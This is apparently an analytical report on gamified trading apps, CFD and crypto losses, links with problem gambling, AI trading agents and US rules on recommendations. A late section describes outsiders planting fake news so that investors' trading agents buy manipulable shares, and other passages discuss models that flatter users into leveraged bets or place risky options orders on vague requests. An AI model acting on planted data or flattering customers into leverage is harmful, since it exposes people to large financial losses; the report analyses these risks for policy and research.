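| Median yearly income after tax | £43,839 | £34,596 | £33,654 |
| Median peak portfolio | £13,348 | £852 | £1,255 |
| Median trades a month | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Had a large loss | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Made a gain on closed positions, among those with a gain or loss | 59% | 55% | 45% |
| Were losing on open positions, among those with a gain or loss | 59% | 85% | 68% |

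According to Gathergood and colleagues, the median customer of a high-feature app made 0.7 trades a month, seven times the 0.1 made by the median customer of a low-feature app. These figures are rounded, and over seven months they amount to about five trades and one, so the true ratio may be closer to five. The averages differ more, at 15 trades a month and one, because some customers of high-feature apps trade very often.

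The researchers then adjusted for age, gender and how long each account had been open. Their overview lists income as another control, but the regression tables don't include it. Income matters only because they measure gains and losses as a share of it. After the adjustment, the differences from low-feature apps, in percentage points, were:

| | Medium-feature apps | High-feature apps | High-feature apps, allowing for CFD and crypto use |
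|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large loss | −1.6 | +4.8 | +0.8 |
| Return on closed positions, as a share of income | No clear difference | −1.3 | No clear difference |
| Return on open positions, as a share of income | −12.7 | −4.2 | No clear difference |

CFDs account for most of the change in the chance of a large loss. Using CFDs was associated with a 10 percentage point higher chance of a large loss, compared with 0.6 points for crypto. Among customers whose app offered CFDs, 21% traded them, at a median leverage of 10:1. Only 36% of the CFD users who realised any returns made a gain. The most aggressive positions, with leverage of 20:1, made up 40% of CFD positions, but only about one in six CFD traders ever opened one.

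### The medium group and the 2022 market fall

Of the three groups, customers of the medium-feature apps had the fewest large losses and the worst returns on open positions. If every extra feature made outcomes worse, they would have fallen between the other two groups on both measures. CFDs and crypto can't explain the poor returns, because none of the medium-feature apps offered either.

When customers opened their accounts probably explains part of the difference between apps. On low-feature apps, 53% of accounts had been open for more than three years, compared with 8% on medium-feature apps. Many customers of low-feature apps could therefore have bought before share prices rose and still been in profit after the 2022 fall. Most customers of high-feature apps had also joined recently, but they closed positions more often, which left them with fewer unrealised losses.

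A few large portfolios probably also contribute to the gap. For a medium-feature customer on the median income, a gap of 12.7% of income is about £2,560, or three times the median portfolio in that group. A typical customer can't have lost that much without leverage, so the gap must come mainly from a minority with much more invested, or from older gains on the low-feature apps.

Small portfolios also make large losses rarer. A customer with the median income and portfolio for their group would have to lose 4% of their portfolio to count as having a large loss on a low-feature app, 47% on a medium-feature app and 31% on a high-feature app. Customers of high-feature apps may therefore have lost a larger share of their investments than the large-loss figures suggest. But the measure also ignores paper losses, which biases it in the other direction, because 60% of customers on low-feature apps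 realised no gain or loss, compared with 31% on high-feature apps.

The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of portfolios with no diversification. Its key findings list 9% on high-feature apps and 13% on low-feature ones, but its results section lists 13.1% on high-feature apps, 8.5% on medium-feature ones and 8.7% on low-feature ones. The key findings seem to have the two numbers swapped, because the regression table also shows a rate 4.4 points higher on high-feature apps than on low-feature ones. Among portfolios worth at least £5,000, the gap is less than one point.

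The market fall matters most for crypto. Bitcoin lost more than two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and November 2022, and crypto users' returns on open positions were 11.8 points worse than other customers'. In a boom year, the same comparison might have made high-feature apps look better than plain ones. CFD results depend less on the market's direction because customers can bet on a fall. Most CFD customers lose money in other years too.

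### Do the products clear the design?

Gathergood and colleagues attribute "virtually all" of the underperformance on high-feature apps to CFDs and crypto. This does not prove that a broker's alerts and leaderboards are harmless, because the alerts may have led customers to CFDs. If they did, controlling for CFD use removes the harm the study set out to measure.

Suppose a plain app and a busy app have 1,000 customers each. The plain app doesn't offer CFDs, and 5% of its customers have a large loss. On the busy app, 200 people trade CFDs and 15% of them have a large loss, as do 5% of the other 800. The busy app therefore has 70 people with large losses and the plain app has 50. Among people who don't trade CFDs, the rate of large losses is the same on both apps.

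The busy app's design caused none of the 20 extra large losses if the 200 CFD traders joined because they wanted CFDs, but all 20 if they joined to buy index funds and moved to CFDs after a series of alerts. The account records and the regression would look the same in both cases.

The adjustment may even make the high-feature apps look less harmful than they are. Only those apps offered CFDs and crypto, so the adjusted figures in effect compare high-feature customers who traded neither product with low-feature customers who could not trade them. People who don't trade CFDs on an app that offers them may be unusually cautious, and without the app's features they might have had fewer losses than the low-feature group.

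Simply offering the products could also be enough to cause losses. The FCA's *Trading apps* review (2025) found that some firms offered complex or high-risk products alongside simpler ones, in a way that could let customers outside the intended market reach the riskier or more complex products. If a customer trades CFDs because the app lists them alongside shares, removing the alerts and prizes would do little good, and the broker would have to move the CFDs elsewhere in the app.

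Some differences remain even without CFDs. The 0.8-point gap in large losses is small but larger than chance would usually produce. Among high-feature customers who didn't use CFDs, 7.4% averaged at least ten trades a month, compared with 1.2% of low-feature customers. However, many of these customers traded crypto, and Gathergood and colleagues couldn't study crypto traders in as much detail.

### How much is self-selection?

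Experiments suggest that self-selection has a large effect. In an online experiment that tested confetti and badges, Chapkovski and colleagues attribute 70% of the difference in trading between gamified and plain platforms to differences between the people who prefer each kind, and 30% to the features themselves. Because this split comes from an experiment, it can't be applied directly to the 4.8-point gap in large losses between real apps.

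The sizes of the effects also suggest that app features explain only part of the difference in trading between apps. In the FCA's 2024 experiment, notifications and a prize draw each raised trading by 11–12%, whereas customers of high-feature apps made five to seven times as many trades as customers of low-feature apps. A real app's features could have a larger combined effect over the long run, but that effect would have to be many times larger to explain the whole difference.

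The same person's appetite for risk can appear in several products. *Are cryptocurrency traders pioneers or just risk-seekers?* (2019) used records from a CFD broker and found that when customers began trading crypto, they also traded shares more often, used more leverage, and earned lower returns on those trades. They used the same broker for both, so a difference between apps can't explain the change. The increase in risk-taking in shares was smaller when crypto prices were especially volatile, which suggests that crypto was already providing the excitement these customers wanted. The broker could still have encouraged the change, for example by promoting crypto and leveraged share trading to the same customers.

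Self-selection doesn't rule out an app's design as a partial cause of losses, because design influences who joins. Confetti and badges may attract people with low financial literacy, who tend to prefer such features. If the app then offers these people CFDs, its design has contributed to their losses even if no alert changes a trade. Whether they are worse off depends on what they would have done with the money otherwise.

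On high-feature apps, 5.1% of customers were in serious financial difficulty, such as being at least 90 days behind on a debt, compared with 1.9% on low-feature apps and 7.3% among CFD users. All three rates were below the general population's 8.4%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difficulties came before or after the trading, so these figures don't establish whether the apps caused them.

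### Links with problem gambling

The FCA's 2022 research surveyed more than 3,000 users of five apps. Four were trading apps, and the fifth was from a more traditional investment platform, with none of the features that worried the regulator. The researchers used a hypothetical investment decision to judge each person's risk appetite, then compared the result with the investments that person reported. On two of the trading apps, both offering crypto, almost half the customers had invested in something potentially beyond their risk appetite. The rate was much lower on the trading apps without crypto, but still higher than on the traditional app.

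This is more direct evidence of a mismatch than the account records, because it suggests that many people take risks they don't want. But the classification seems to depend on which products people chose, not how much they invested, so a cautious person with £20 of bitcoin in a £20,000 portfolio might have counted as mismatched. Friends or social media, rather than the app, could also cause the mismatch.

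The survey also used the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard nine-item questionnaire, with gambling terms replaced by investing terms. By this measure, 3.75% of participants showed problem gambling behaviour, close to the 3.5% rate among online gamblers. More than 20% were at least "at risk". At-risk scores were more common among users of apps with more features, even after adjusting for demographics.

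Rewording gambling questions for investing can change what an answer means. One original question asks whether people have borrowed money or sold anything to get money to gamble. Someone who sells one fund to buy another could truthfully answer yes to the investing version. The similar rates for investors and gamblers therefore don't show that the two groups suffer similar harm.

Gathergood and colleagues looked for the same kind of behaviour in account records. Their index of "potentially problematic engagement" gives a customer one point for each of the following:

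- making more than one trade a day on average
- replacing the whole portfolio at least seven times in the seven months
- opening and closing a position on the same day, even once
- trading between 11pm and 6am more than once every five nights
- making more than one manual deposit a week
- depositing and withdrawing money on the same day, even once
- never holding more than one asset, not counting funds
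- having more than £100 invested while at least 90 days behind on a debt

A score of three or four counts as moderate, and five or more as high. On high-feature apps, 5.6% of customers had moderate scores, compared with 0.21% on low-feature apps. Without CFD traders, the figure for high-feature apps falls to 1.5%, still about seven times the low-feature rate. About one in four CFD traders had at least a moderate score.

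Customers with high scores were 64 percentage points more likely to have a large loss than customers with no points, or 54 points after allowing for CFD and crypto use. Part of this link is built into the measures. A large loss counts only when a customer closes a position, and several items on the index give points for frequent opening and closing. CFD users also score points for ordinary use of a short-term product. The index leaves out leverage so that the researchers could compare apps with and without it, so someone who made a single trade at 20:1 leverage and held it overnight might score nothing.

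Other research finds a strong overlap between traders and gamblers. In one study described in *Stock and cryptocurrency trading and problem gambling behavior*, 90.8% of day traders also took part in traditional forms of gambling, a significantly higher share than among adults in general. *The Gamblification of Investing* (Newall and Weiss-Cohen, 2022) links both frequent trading and gambling to overconfidence, impulsiveness and sensation seeking. These shared traits support the view that apps attract people already prone to losses, but they would also make people easier for an app to influence.

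Estimates of how many investors have a gambling-like problem vary with the definition. *Gambling-Like Day Trading During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites an estimate of about 8%, twice the FCA's figure. Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate condition from problem gambling. In a systematic review, *Problematic trading*, six of the ten papers that treated excessive trading as a behavioural addiction described it as possibly part of problem gambling.

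### Would these customers gamble instead?

People who lose money on a trading app could still be better off if they would otherwise have lost more at an online casino. Gathergood and colleagues raise this possibility and cite a study of 140,000 British consumers in which about 90% of gamblers lost money over 12 months. Most CFD users lose money too, but someone who switches from betting to buying shares on an app without leverage is probably better off.

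There is some evidence that people switch between gambling and trading. *Buy High, Sell Low*, a study of crypto traders who had come to harm, cites findings that problem gamblers may use crypto trading as an alternative to gambling. *Gambling Away Stability* studied American households' transactions as states legalised online sports betting at different times. Betting reduced people's investments, especially among households short of money. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling*, for each dollar bet, stock investment fell by about two dollars, including on platforms associated with the "meme stock" craze, while crypto investment fell less.

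These results don't support the idea that trading apps mainly keep people away from betting. If households were only swapping exciting trades for bets, investment would be unlikely to fall by twice the amount they bet. Deposits also fell at robo-advisers, which people use mostly for long-term saving. The study tested what happens when betting becomes easier, so it can't show whether people would bet more if trading apps became less exciting.

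### Data that would separate the explanations

Gathergood and colleagues asked the firms for results from any tests they had run on how engagement features affect customers, but none had run such tests by the end of 2022. The researchers also asked for customers' risk preferences and signs of vulnerability, but the firms collected little demographic information and didn't record it consistently.

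A broker could get the clearest answer by withholding app features from a random group of new customers for a year while offering everyone the same products. It would compare how many people in each group opened a first CFD, how much leverage they used, how much they deposited and how much money they had left. Any difference would come from the app's design. If 7% of customers normally have a large loss, a test with about 11,000 people in each group, which a large broker could manage, would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 8%.

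That test would miss people who join the app because of the features. To measure this effect, a broker could randomly show some potential customers ads with the prizes and leaderboards and show others plain ads, then compare who joins.

Regulators could learn something about whether apps cause losses without running an experiment. If apps removed features at different times without changing the products they offered, researchers could compare how customers' losses changed after each removal with how they changed over the same period at apps that kept the features. They would also need a record of what each customer saw and when, including alerts and the default leverage on the order form, to check whether an alert came before or after a customer's first CFD trade.

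About 10% of the people in the FCA's data were active on more than one app. Gathergood and colleagues treated each account as a separate observation, but researchers could compare the same person's behaviour on a high-feature app and a low-feature one. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a taste for risk. It wouldn't settle the question alone, because someone might choose one app for a pension and another for betting on Tesla. Bank records of gambling payments would help show whether money that stops going to one app ends up in savings or at a bookmaker.

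## What changes when the recommender is a chatbot or a trading agent?

A chatbot can discuss a trade with a customer, and a trading agent can also place it. A vague wish to make money can therefore become a specific leveraged order within minutes, without the customer opening an order form. The same software can talk a customer out of a bad trade. Researchers have measured how much risk language models favour and how closely people follow AI advice, but none of the work described below measures whether agents lead customers to use more leverage.

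### Trading agents in late 2026

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents, such as Claude and ChatGPT, to its platform, in a test version limited to shares. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a language model operate another company's software. Robinhood soon added options, as The Information reported in July, and later crypto.

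On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which work inside its app and need no technical setup. The customer names the agent, chooses a language model, puts money into a separate account and types instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration that offered three models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Luna, the cheapest, is free until the end of the year. Customers pay for the others by the amount of text processed.

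The agent can spend only the money in its own account. By default, the customer has to approve each trade, but they can turn this off at any time. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat an instruction around the clock. Customers can also subscribe to "Agent Apps", which give the agent extra data for $5 to $30 a month. Of the nine apps with listed prices, four use options data, including the most expensive.

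The rollout has at least begun. Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would get agents that week, but Robinhood's announcement said only that agents were coming "soon" to eligible American customers. On 27 October, Robinhood chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that customers could now trade through an agent inside the app, according to a Chinese transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). At the end of that month, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* offered the agents but listed Loops as coming soon.

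Options are the clearest route to leverage for these agents. Finder, a comparison site, reported in November that agents could buy shares, options and crypto, but not trade futures or event contracts, or place options orders that combine several contracts. An agent that can only buy options can lose everything it pays for them, but no more. Agents can presumably also buy leveraged funds, since these trade like shares.

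It is less clear whether customers can borrow to trade through Robinhood's built-in agent. The *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the agent in July 2026 allowed for margin accounts, but the terms for customers may differ.

Robinhood's customers can get more leverage by trading for themselves. The September announcement included plans for perpetual futures, and by the October call Tenev described them as a product Robinhood offered. 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股？*, a Chinese report on the announcement, gives the maximum leverage as 10:1 on bitcoin and ether and 3:1 on six other cryptocurrencies. When Robinhood launched agentic trading in May, it listed futures among the products agents would later be able to trade. If that comes to include perpetual futures, an agent running a Loop could open a 10:1 bitcoin position while its owner slept. It could also reduce a position before an overnight fall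 wiped out the margin.

Some rivals already allow more. Webull lets outside agents trade futures, according to Finder, and Roberts lists eToro and Coinbase among the firms that let customers connect their own agents. SoFi has been more cautious, with a tool called Composer that carries out fixed strategies the customer has reviewed.

Before it had agents, Robinhood offered an assistant called Cortex. Cortex writes short market digests, which Robinhood introduced in Britain in 2025, according to ChartMill. It can also suggest options trades. A customer who expects a share to rise could simply buy it. If the assistant responds with a list of options trades instead, it nudges the customer toward leverage, even when every trade on the list suits the customer's forecast.

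### What the usage figures mean

Robinhood reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses are not trades, although Roberts describes them as agents "transacting". In June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools. Seven looked up information such as prices and balances, one simulated orders, one placed them and one cancelled them.

The value of the trades confirms that agents don't make 30 million trades a day. About 200,000 customers had opened agent accounts by November, and their agents had traded more than $1.6 billion, according to Finder. That is roughly $15 million per trading day. At 30 million trades a day, the average trade would be worth about 50 cents.

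Tenev told investors in October that these accounts held more than $250 million, or about $1,250 each. The agents had therefore traded more than six times the accounts' value in around five months. Robinhood's customers as a whole have nearly $400 billion on the platform and traded $956 billion of shares in the second quarter. At that rate, they would trade about four times their holdings in five months. Agent accounts seem to trade more relative to their size, and the real gap is probably wider because they started from zero in May. But the agents' total may include crypto and options, and people who try a trading agent were likely active traders already.

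None of these figures measures how much of the trading was in options or on borrowed money. An agent that bought and sold an index fund every day would have high turnover without using leverage.

### From an alert to a conversation

Unlike a push notification, a chatbot can respond to a customer's doubts. If a customer asks about buying an option and then worries about losing money, the chatbot might reply that the option will probably expire worthless, or that the loss can't exceed the premium. Both statements could be true, but the second is more likely to lead to a trade. A compliance officer can read every version of a standard alert before the broker sends it, but can't read every answer a chatbot might give.

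Agents also have far more personal information to work with. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent connected to Robinhood can see all of the customer's accounts, positions, past orders and watchlists, even though it can trade in only one account. A typical learned recommender would reduce such data to a score for each product, while a language model can use the data to argue for or against a trade. After a customer has lost $400 on Tesla options, for example, it could warn against chasing the loss or suggest a way to win the money back.

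An agent that can see all of a customer's accounts could give better advice. If a customer asks for a leveraged bet on chipmakers but already has most of their savings in chipmakers, the agent could point this out before placing the order. One of Robinhood's sample requests is for the agent to list the risks in the customer's portfolio.

Agents can also remove the customer's chance to think before a trade. A setting that requires the customer to approve each trade preserves that chance, though it may be brief. Someone who has approved 40 sensible trades will probably look less carefully at the next one, or turn approvals off. According to Finder, Robinhood is still introducing approvals for outside agents, so some customers who use those agents don't have the setting yet.

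Under the employee test terms, testers could set the agent to run a task every minute, or 390 times in a normal American trading day. With approvals off, they might never see the quotes and risk disclosures that usually appear before a trade. Turning the agent off would not cancel orders it had already sent.

A standing instruction can add leverage that nobody asked for. Another of Robinhood's sample requests is to buy $100 of a share every time it falls 2% or more in a day. Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into an agent account that allows borrowing, and raises each purchase to $500. Ten purchases use up the cash, and the next one is made with borrowed money. If the share falls 2% on 15 days without recovering in between, the customer ends up with about $6,500 of shares and a debt of $2,500, which is leverage of about 1.6:1. A customer placing each order by hand would be more likely to notice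 when the cash ran out.

Outsiders can try to influence an agent too. Finder cites an academic review that found trading agents are vulnerable to manipulated or unverified data. Someone who wants to push up the price of a small company's shares may only need to plant posts or fake news where investors' agents look for information, rather than persuade thousands of investors directly. Robinhood's sample requests include searching news and industry reports for "little-known tickers", and little-known shares are usually the easiest to manipulate.

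### How "make my money grow fast" becomes an options order

Suppose a customer called Dana puts $1,250 into an agent account, subscribes to a $30-a-month options-data app and types "make my money grow fast". In this invented example, her agent goes through these steps:

1. The app sends the model Dana's request with her balance, her holdings and a list of tools, one of which places options orders.
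2. The model interprets "fast". An index fund that gains 7% a year takes about ten years to double, so a literal reading of the request rules it out.
3. The agent consults the options-data app, which shows heavy buying of options on a chipmaker that will soon report its earnings.
4. The share costs $100, and the right to buy it at that price within a month costs $3. Each contract covers 100 shares, so the agent proposes four contracts. They cost $1,200 and control $40,000 of shares.
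5. Dana's phone displays the order, and she approves it.

If the share is at or below $100 when the options expire, Dana loses 96% of her account. She profits only if the share rises above $103. De Silva and colleagues found that options are especially expensive just before earnings announcements. Dana never asked for leverage, and the options data may have been accurate.

Each party had a chance to stop the order:

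| Party | What it gains | How it could stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Any profit on the trade | Tell the agent how much she can afford to lose, or reject the order |
| Model maker | Fees for using the model | Train the model to ask about goals and losses before it picks a product |
| Data seller | A monthly subscription | Show how often buyers of similar options lose money |
| Broker | Income from the trade | Keep options from the agent, or block orders that risk most of an account |

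Based on the earlier estimates of Robinhood's income, the broker would earn about $1.76 from Dana's four contracts, compared with 16 cents if she spent the same money on shares. The model maker has less reason to care which she buys, but it charges for the text its model processes, so it earns more from an agent that checks the market every minute than from one that buys an index fund once a month.

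The data seller's fee puts subtler pressure on Dana to take risks. At $30 a month, it comes to $360 a year, or 29% of her account. She would have to earn that much just to cover the fee, and cautious investments won't provide it. Even a $10-a-month app would cost her nearly 10% a year. These fees hardly matter to someone with $100,000 in an agent account, but the average account is closer in size to Dana's.

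Separating the broker from the model maker could also protect customers. A broker that trains its own recommender can reward it for every trade that follows a suggestion. In Robinhood's employee test, Anthropic supplied the model under a contract that barred it from training on the testers' data. If the same rule covers customers and every model maker, the model makers can't train their models on which answers lead Robinhood's customers to trade. That would remove one part of the feedback loop that can make a learned recommender drift toward leverage.

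Robinhood can still influence what the agent does, because it chooses which models to offer, which one is free and which tools they can use. In the test, it also kept records of the conversations, partly to improve the product. A broker could use such records to find which built-in instructions or set of tools led to the most trades, without retraining any model. There is no evidence that Robinhood does this.

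Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents. According to Roberts, Robinhood regards hosting them as different from giving financial advice, and compares their suggestions to what a customer might hear from a friend or find online. Unlike an agent, a friend usually can't see the customer's order history or place the trade. House Democrats asked the SEC in June how it oversees agentic trading. Who is liable remains unsettled.

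### How much risk do language models recommend?

Models differ in how much risk their answers favour. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) repeatedly gave GPT, Gemini and Llama a standard risk questionnaire. GPT's answers were moderately aggressive, Gemini's were moderate and Llama's were more conservative. All three models' answers generally favoured long-term investing, which is somewhat reassuring because most leveraged products suit only short holding periods.

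A customer who picks a model from a menu may therefore also be picking a level of risk without knowing it. GPT's answers varied the most, so a customer who dislikes one answer could ask again and might get a bolder one. But the study came out before Robinhood offered agents based on GPT-6, and newer models may behave differently. A questionnaire also doesn't test how a model would act with an options tool and a customer in a hurry.

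Cho and colleagues assigned the models personas that differed in age, wealth and investment experience, and each model adjusted its risk profile to the persona, some more than others. An agent told that Dana is 24 and has little in savings should therefore answer differently from one told nothing about her. This responsiveness also makes the models easy to mislead. Someone who wants a riskier trade can claim ten years' experience, and a chatbot can't check that unless it can see the account history.

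Models also favor some investments over others. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested favored shares of large companies and contrarian strategies, which usually involve buying shares that have fallen. Favoring large companies probably reduces risk, because their shares tend to be less volatile than those of small ones. Many Robinhood customers already buy after falls, so an agent might reinforce that habit.

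These preferences often turned into confirmation bias, with the models keeping their first judgement despite evidence against it. This is a bigger problem with leverage, which leaves less time to change course. Lee and colleagues studied investment analysis and did not give the models leveraged accounts, so this added danger is an inference from their results.

Investors may not gain much by checking one model's recommendation against another's. *Unanimously Bullish* is a November 2026 paper on correlated bias in trading signals from independent language models. If models tend to be optimistic about the same shares at the same time, agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their views separately. The paper also cites work by Zhi and colleagues on "product bias", a model's tendency to favour particular investments.

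Flattery could matter more for leverage than any of these biases. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to tell users what they want to hear. If a customer writes "I'm sure Nvidia will jump this week, what's the best way to play it?", a flattering model would accept the forecast and look for the trade that pays most if it comes true, which is usually a leveraged one. The confirmation bias that Lee and colleagues found is different because the model sticks to its own view instead of adopting the user's. None of the studies described here measures how often flattery leads to riskier advice.

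### Do people follow AI advice?

An experiment that predates trading agents suggests that people follow AI advice about as readily as human advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (Di Fonzo and Kan, 2024) describes an online trial by the Ontario Securities Commission. Participants saw a suggestion, then decided how to divide a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, bonds and cash. The suggestion came from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human adviser using an AI tool, and was either sound or unsound by ordinary investing principles.

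People followed sound suggestions more closely than unsound ones. How closely they followed a suggestion varied only slightly with who made it, and those differences could have been due to chance. The trial therefore provides no evidence that investors discount advice because it comes from AI, though it can't rule out a modest difference. People may also be more careful with real money than with the trial's hypothetical $20,000.

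The trial also left out most of the features that set today's systems apart. Participants saw a single suggestion about a conventional mix of investments. They had no conversation with the AI tool, could not choose leveraged products and had to make the final decision themselves. An adviser that can answer objections may be more persuasive than a single suggestion. A system that can place the trade itself has less need to persuade the investor.

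### When the model argues back

Tenev has said that models sometimes "fight you" on trades, which suggests that a model maker's training can restrain customers even on a platform that earns money when they trade. Fixed-rule alerts and popularity lists might display a warning, but they can't ask why someone wants to put a month's rent into options that expire on Friday.

The remark is only an anecdote, from the head of a company that wants its agents to look safe and useful. It doesn't show how often models object, whether they object more to leveraged trades than to others, or whether customers listen. Some objections may also be mistaken. A model that resisted every options order would hinder a customer who wanted to buy options to protect shares they already owned.

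Competition could weaken the restraint. A customer whose model keeps objecting can choose another from the menu or connect an outside agent that objects less. A broker could also drop a model that customers find irritating. Model makers have some reasons to preserve the restraint, including their reputations and the risk of lawsuits, but they also want people to keep using their models.

Robinhood could test whether agents raise leverage by randomly varying which model the app suggests first, or how prominently it offers to turn approvals off, and then comparing customers' borrowing, options trading and losses across all their accounts. This would be fairer than comparing each customer's agent account with the account they trade themselves, because people may use the two for different purposes. Robinhood already has much of the necessary data. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff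 can check what a customer asked an agent to do against what the agent did.

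## When is a platform legally responsible for its nudges?

In the United States, a broker has to act in a customer's best interest only when it recommends something. If alerts, ranked lists and trading agents don't make recommendations, this duty doesn't apply, however much they affect what people buy. Britain has a broader rule, which a platform can break without recommending anything if its design causes foreseeable harm.

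American rules require every message from a broker to be fair and balanced, and IOSCO notes that communications about options must meet stricter standards. But a truthful alert that a volatile share has risen 8% can meet those standards and still lead someone to buy an option on it.

### What counts as a recommendation in America

The duty comes from the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), which applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction or an investment strategy to a retail customer. A message urging a customer to start borrowing to buy shares could therefore count as recommending a strategy. The SEC chose not to define "recommendation", as JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Enhanced Standard of Conduct* explains. Instead, the SEC kept several traditional factors, including whether a message could reasonably look like a "call to action" and whether the broker tailored it to the customer.

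These factors appear in NASD's *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), guidance on online messages from the body that then oversaw American brokers. Its successor is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The test is objective, so a broker can't escape it by saying that it didn't mean to recommend anything. No single factor decides the matter, but NASD gave examples on each side of the line:

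| Generally not a recommendation | Generally a recommendation |
|---|---|
| News or price alerts about shares the customer owns or follows, if the customer chooses what to receive | A message encouraging selected customers to buy a particular share |
| A search tool that ranks shares by criteria the customer picks | A list of specific investments to suit the goal, age and risk tolerance the customer entered |
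| Research pages, even with "buy" ratings, that customers look up themselves | An email urging customers to buy from a list of "buy"-rated shares in one sector |
| Carrying out an order that was the customer's own idea | Specific suggestions to buy or sell, based on the broker's analysis of the customer's financial or online activity |

NASD's last example of a recommendation, written in 2001, describes a personalised model well. If a learned recommender analyses a customer's taps and then suggests buying a 2x fund, the suggestion would probably count as a recommendation.

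Fixed-rule alerts are harder to classify. The Robinhood notifications that Moss studied were about shares customers already owned or followed, so they resemble the alerts NASD excluded. But NASD's exclusion assumes the customer chose what to receive, and Robinhood sent these automatically. The CFD broker in Arnold and colleagues' study picked the recipients itself, and most had never traded or looked up the share. NASD told brokers to review unrequested messages of this kind carefully, whether a person or a computer program decides to send them, but it didn't say they always count as recommendations.

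A list of the day's biggest movers probably isn't a recommendation if every customer sees the same list. Robinhood's list seems to have changed what its customers bought, and NASD allowed regulators to consider how strongly a message would influence a trade. But it also matters whether the message is tailored to the customer, and such a list isn't.

NASD stated that a broker also can't use a disclaimer to avoid its duty if the message would reasonably come across as a recommendation. Robinhood (2026) says in its February terms for the Cortex assistant that Cortex's responses are not recommendations. The assistant can also display a pre-filled order when a customer asks to trade. If the customer typed "buy $200 of Ford", Robinhood would only be carrying out an order. If the customer asked what to buy and the assistant named a share after looking at their portfolio, the disclaimer would be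 much less convincing. Under those terms, the assistant could not place options or futures orders, which limits how much leverage it could lead customers to take on.

### What the duty requires

A broker that makes a recommendation needs a reasonable basis for believing it is in the customer's best interest. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the subject says this depends on understanding the customer, including their experience, goals and tolerance for risk. Few brokers, for example, could justify recommending a one-week option to someone saving for a house deposit. Staff also expect the broker to consider reasonably available alternatives. They assess the recommendation as of the time the broker made it, so a later profit or loss wouldn't determine whether it was justified.

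Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply to trades that customers direct themselves, and it gives customers no new right to sue, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Issues Interpretive Release* (2019). Customers therefore depend largely on regulators to enforce it.

A broker could also nudge a customer in several small steps, none of which is obviously a recommendation. On Monday it might send a price alert, on Tuesday a message that other customers are buying, and on Wednesday a link to an order form with an amount already filled in. NASD's test allows regulators to consider a set of messages together, but they would need a record of everything the customer saw.

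### The rule the SEC withdrew

In July 2023, two years after its request for comment on digital engagement practices, the SEC proposed a rule that would have closed much of this gap. The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that a firm used to predict, guide, direct or optimise for investors' behaviour. It would have applied whenever a firm used such technology to interact with investors, even if it made no recommendation. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it.

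A broker whose recommender scored products by expected revenue could have removed revenue from the score. If the score was based on the number of trades, the conflict of interest would have been less obvious, and the broker would have had to test whether the ranking favoured its own interests in practice.

Industry groups objected that the definition was broad enough to include spreadsheets and simple calculators. They also argued that securities law normally lets firms disclose a conflict instead of removing it, and that the SEC lacked the authority to require more. Supporters replied that disclosure does little to protect customers from software that can learn which message makes each of them trade.

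The complaint that the rule was too broad was reasonable, since a retirement calculator is much less dangerous than a ranking model trained on trading revenue. The SEC could have addressed it by covering only systems that choose which trades to promote. The supporters had the better argument on disclosure. In the FCA's experiment with simple features, people spent longer on the app but didn't look at its risk information any more often. A notice about conflicts of interest would probably get even less attention.

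On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. The SEC's withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future rule would need a new proposal. According to the law firm Proskauer, most observers already doubted that the current commissioners would adopt the rules. The firm thinks the spread of AI may eventually lead the SEC to act, but probably with a very different rule.

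SEC examiners continue to check how firms use AI. According to Armstrong Teasdale's *Key SEC Updates*, they are focusing especially on AI used to advise retail investors or make recommendations to them. The long-standing question of what counts as a recommendation remains unresolved.

An April 2026 statement by SEC staff suggests that a ranking based on opinion carries more legal risk than one based on facts that anyone can check. The statement addresses when crypto trading software may have to register as a broker. According to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Crypto User Interfaces*, the software can sort the possible routes for a trade by verifiable criteria such as price or speed, but calling one route the "most reliable" is a judgement and can bring the software closer to acting as a broker. The statement is about how to carry out a trade, not what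 to buy, so it doesn't directly answer the question for a platform like Robinhood, which is already a broker.

### Cases against Robinhood

In December 2020, Massachusetts's securities regulator accused Robinhood of using game-like features in its app to encourage inexperienced customers to trade. The regulator relied on a state rule that makes brokers fiduciaries, meaning they must put the customer's interests first. The rule is stricter than the federal one but, like it, applies only when a broker gives advice or makes a recommendation. Robinhood challenged the rule's validity, and the state's highest court upheld it in August 2023.

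The two sides settled in January 2024, before any court had decided whether confetti or a list of popular shares could amount to a recommendation. Robinhood paid $7.5 million, which is about two days of its options revenue at the 2026 rate. According to IOSCO, it also agreed to:

- remove emojis from every stage of a transaction
- stop using certain confetti and other celebrations tied to how often people trade
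- stop sending certain generalised push notifications
- stop using certain features that mimic games of chance

These terms concern simple features, and the evidence of an effect is stronger for alerts than for confetti. The notification term mentions only generalised messages, not those that a learned model writes or selects for one customer, which would be more likely to count as recommendations.

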